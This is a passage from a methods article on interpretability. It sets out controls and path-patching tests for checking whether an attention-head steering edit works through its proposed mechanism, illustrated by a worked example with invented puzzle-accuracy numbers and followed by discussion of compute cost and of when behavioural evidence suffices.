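5. Compare the edit with several kinds of control. These include many random head sets with the same number of heads in each layer, the same heads boosting the wrong sentences, and equally sharp attention at random positions. If the edit beats all of 20 random sets, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is close to the minimum. Kadir and Sonntag also recommend matching the heads' usual attention to the image and trying head sets of different sizes. On one group of tasks, a random set achieved 73% of their selected heads' steering effect (0.102 compared with 0.139), which leaves only 0.037 that depends on the selection.

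6. Reverse the edit. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a control that keeps the heads and the strength but reverses every steering direction. If boosting the premises helps because the model uses them, suppressing them should usually hurt. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, neither sign consistently beat the other, which is hard to square with a direction that stands for correct reasoning.

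7. Use strengths near the model's normal range, and show how the effect grows with strength. An edit that works only when heads ignore everything except the target says little about how those heads behave when they also attend to other text.

8. Undo the change on the named path alone. The edit stays on, but the researcher restores the original signal along the proposed path, using path patching or frozen attention. If the explanation is right, most of the improvement should disappear. Undoing a different path should matter much less.

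9. Test necessity and sufficiency in the unedited model. Heads that can replace one another have to be removed together, and since effects may not add up, the researcher should restore components as well as remove them.

10. Measure the damage to other tasks, and predict a result that nobody has used to build the explanation.

The early steps can show that heads affect a task without showing that they are specific to it, as in Huang's own experiment. Intervening on five heads chosen on one half of a word-copying task lowered the log-probability of the right word on the other half by an average of 0.412 nats per head. The averages were 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the chosen five. The heads clearly affect the copying task, but Huang couldn't show that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic (p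 = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so the evidence doesn't justify calling them copying heads.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher claims that boosting attention to the premises of a puzzle makes a model reason from them. The numbers here are invented. The model answers 400 puzzles like the one about the museum. The right answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest, so a general push towards "no" can't raise the score. The researcher uses other puzzles to choose 40 attention heads, then adds 2 to those heads' attention logits for the premises. Accuracy rises from 62% to 78%.

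The researcher proposes that the boosted heads copy the rule about the closing day to the sentence that gives the current day, and that a later group of heads then carries the conclusion, open or shut, from that sentence to the position where the answer appears.

The table shows results that would support or defeat each of the three claims. Percentages are accuracy unless the row says otherwise.

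| Claim | Test | Supporting result | Defeating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changed behaviour | Compare answers with and without the edit | 80 fixed, 16 broken | 30 fixed, 26 broken |
| The change ran through the edited weights | Record the premises' share of attention in the 40 heads | Rises from 0.10 to 0.45 | Stays at 0.10 |
| | Leave the edit on, but force the 40 heads' weights back to their old values | 62% | 75% |
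| The change ran through the named pathway | Boost the premises in 20 matched random head sets | 57–66% | 59–80% |
| | Boost other sentences in the chosen heads | 60% | 77% |
| | Undo the named path | 64% | 77% |
| | Undo the direct path from the boosted heads to the output | 77% | 63% |
| | Copy the later heads' output from a puzzle that closes on another day | 70% of answers change | 40% change |
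| | Copy it from a reworded puzzle that closes on the same day | 5% of answers change | 38% change |

In the case that supports the first claim, the edit fixes 64 more answers than it breaks, which accounts for the full 16-point gain. In the case that defeats the claim, the net gain is 4 answers out of 400, which could easily be luck.

The second claim fails if the code never changed the weights, or if it also changed something else. A vector added to the residual stream could easily produce the 75% in the third row, but an edit to the attention logits alone should bring the result back to exactly 62%.

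Most of the tests concern the third claim, and they rule out different alternatives. If boosting random heads works as well, the effect doesn't depend on the chosen heads. If boosting attention to other sentences also works, the effect doesn't depend on the premises. The two path tests distinguish the proposed inference from a simpler explanation, that the boosted heads directly raise the probability of a word such as "no" or "open". In the last two rows, which follow Quirke's control, copying from another puzzle should change the answer when the closing day differs but not when only the wording differs.

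Real results would probably be less tidy. Undoing the named path might bring accuracy down to 71%, removing 7 of the 16 points. The researcher could say that the path contributes to the improvement, but not that it explains most of it. The remaining 9 points might come from another path, or from an interaction between the two.

Even a full set of supporting results would leave some explanations of the edit unproved. For instance, if most of the premises' extra attention came from the attention sink, the researcher would need a separate test before saying that the edit works by reducing attention to a distracting sentence.

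The researcher also has to distinguish how the edited model reasons from how the unedited one does. If removing the 40 heads without any boost lowers accuracy from 62% to 53%, the model normally depends on them. If accuracy only falls to 61%, other heads may be compensating, so the researcher should find the likely substitutes and remove both groups. If accuracy still barely changes, the boost may have made the model use a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use. The edit could still make the model reason from the premises, but it would be weak evidence of how the unedited model solves these puzzles.

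### Cost

The tests in the worked example would take roughly 40 passes through the 400 puzzles, or 16,000 short runs. That is a quarter of the runs Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed to learn which heads' attention to trust. Huang's whole experiment on GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a computer without a graphics card. The 1,000 random draws added almost no time, because Huang removed each head once and then averaged the stored effects for each draw. This shortcut never removes several heads together, so it would miss redundancy between them.

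Larger models and long chains of thought increase the compute needed for every run. Barez and colleagues accept that their full evaluation programme, which also covers stability and whether people can use the explanations, could require too many resources for large studies. Researchers' time is often scarcer than compute. Random controls and wrong-position controls need little more than a loop around existing code, but researchers have to work out a candidate pathway before they can test it. Those without the resources to trace a pathway can still run the simpler controls and make the first or second claim.

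### When behavioural evidence is enough

Someone who wants a chatbot to follow its instructions may not care how an attention edit achieves this. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues (2025), who judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than by whether they reveal a model's true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would hold for the test task but not for the others. Their examples include edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when the user rephrases the question, and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

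An explanation matters when someone wants to extrapolate, but even a pathway confirmed by path patching doesn't guarantee that an edit will generalise. The model in the worked example might use different heads for puzzles with five premises, or for the same puzzles in French. Someone who plans to use the edit on those puzzles has to test it on them.

Behavioural evidence is enough when the claim is about behaviour, the test questions resemble those the tool will face, and users can tell when it fails. Boosting a formatting instruction is a good example, because a program can check whether the output is valid JSON. Under Lin and Liu's norm, such a study wouldn't have to list identification assumptions if it made no causal claims about the model's internals. It would still need a comparison with simpler methods, because in Koh and colleagues' experiments, adding a short phrase stopped unwanted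 reasoning more often than editing attention did.

The case is different when people rely on the explanation. Suppose a developer boosts attention to a safety rule, sees more refusals on a set of harmful requests, and concludes that the model now uses the rule to determine which requests to refuse. The developer would then expect the model to apply the rule to new kinds of request and to answer harmless ones. If the boost just makes refusals more likely, the model may do neither, and a test containing only harmful requests wouldn't reveal the problem.
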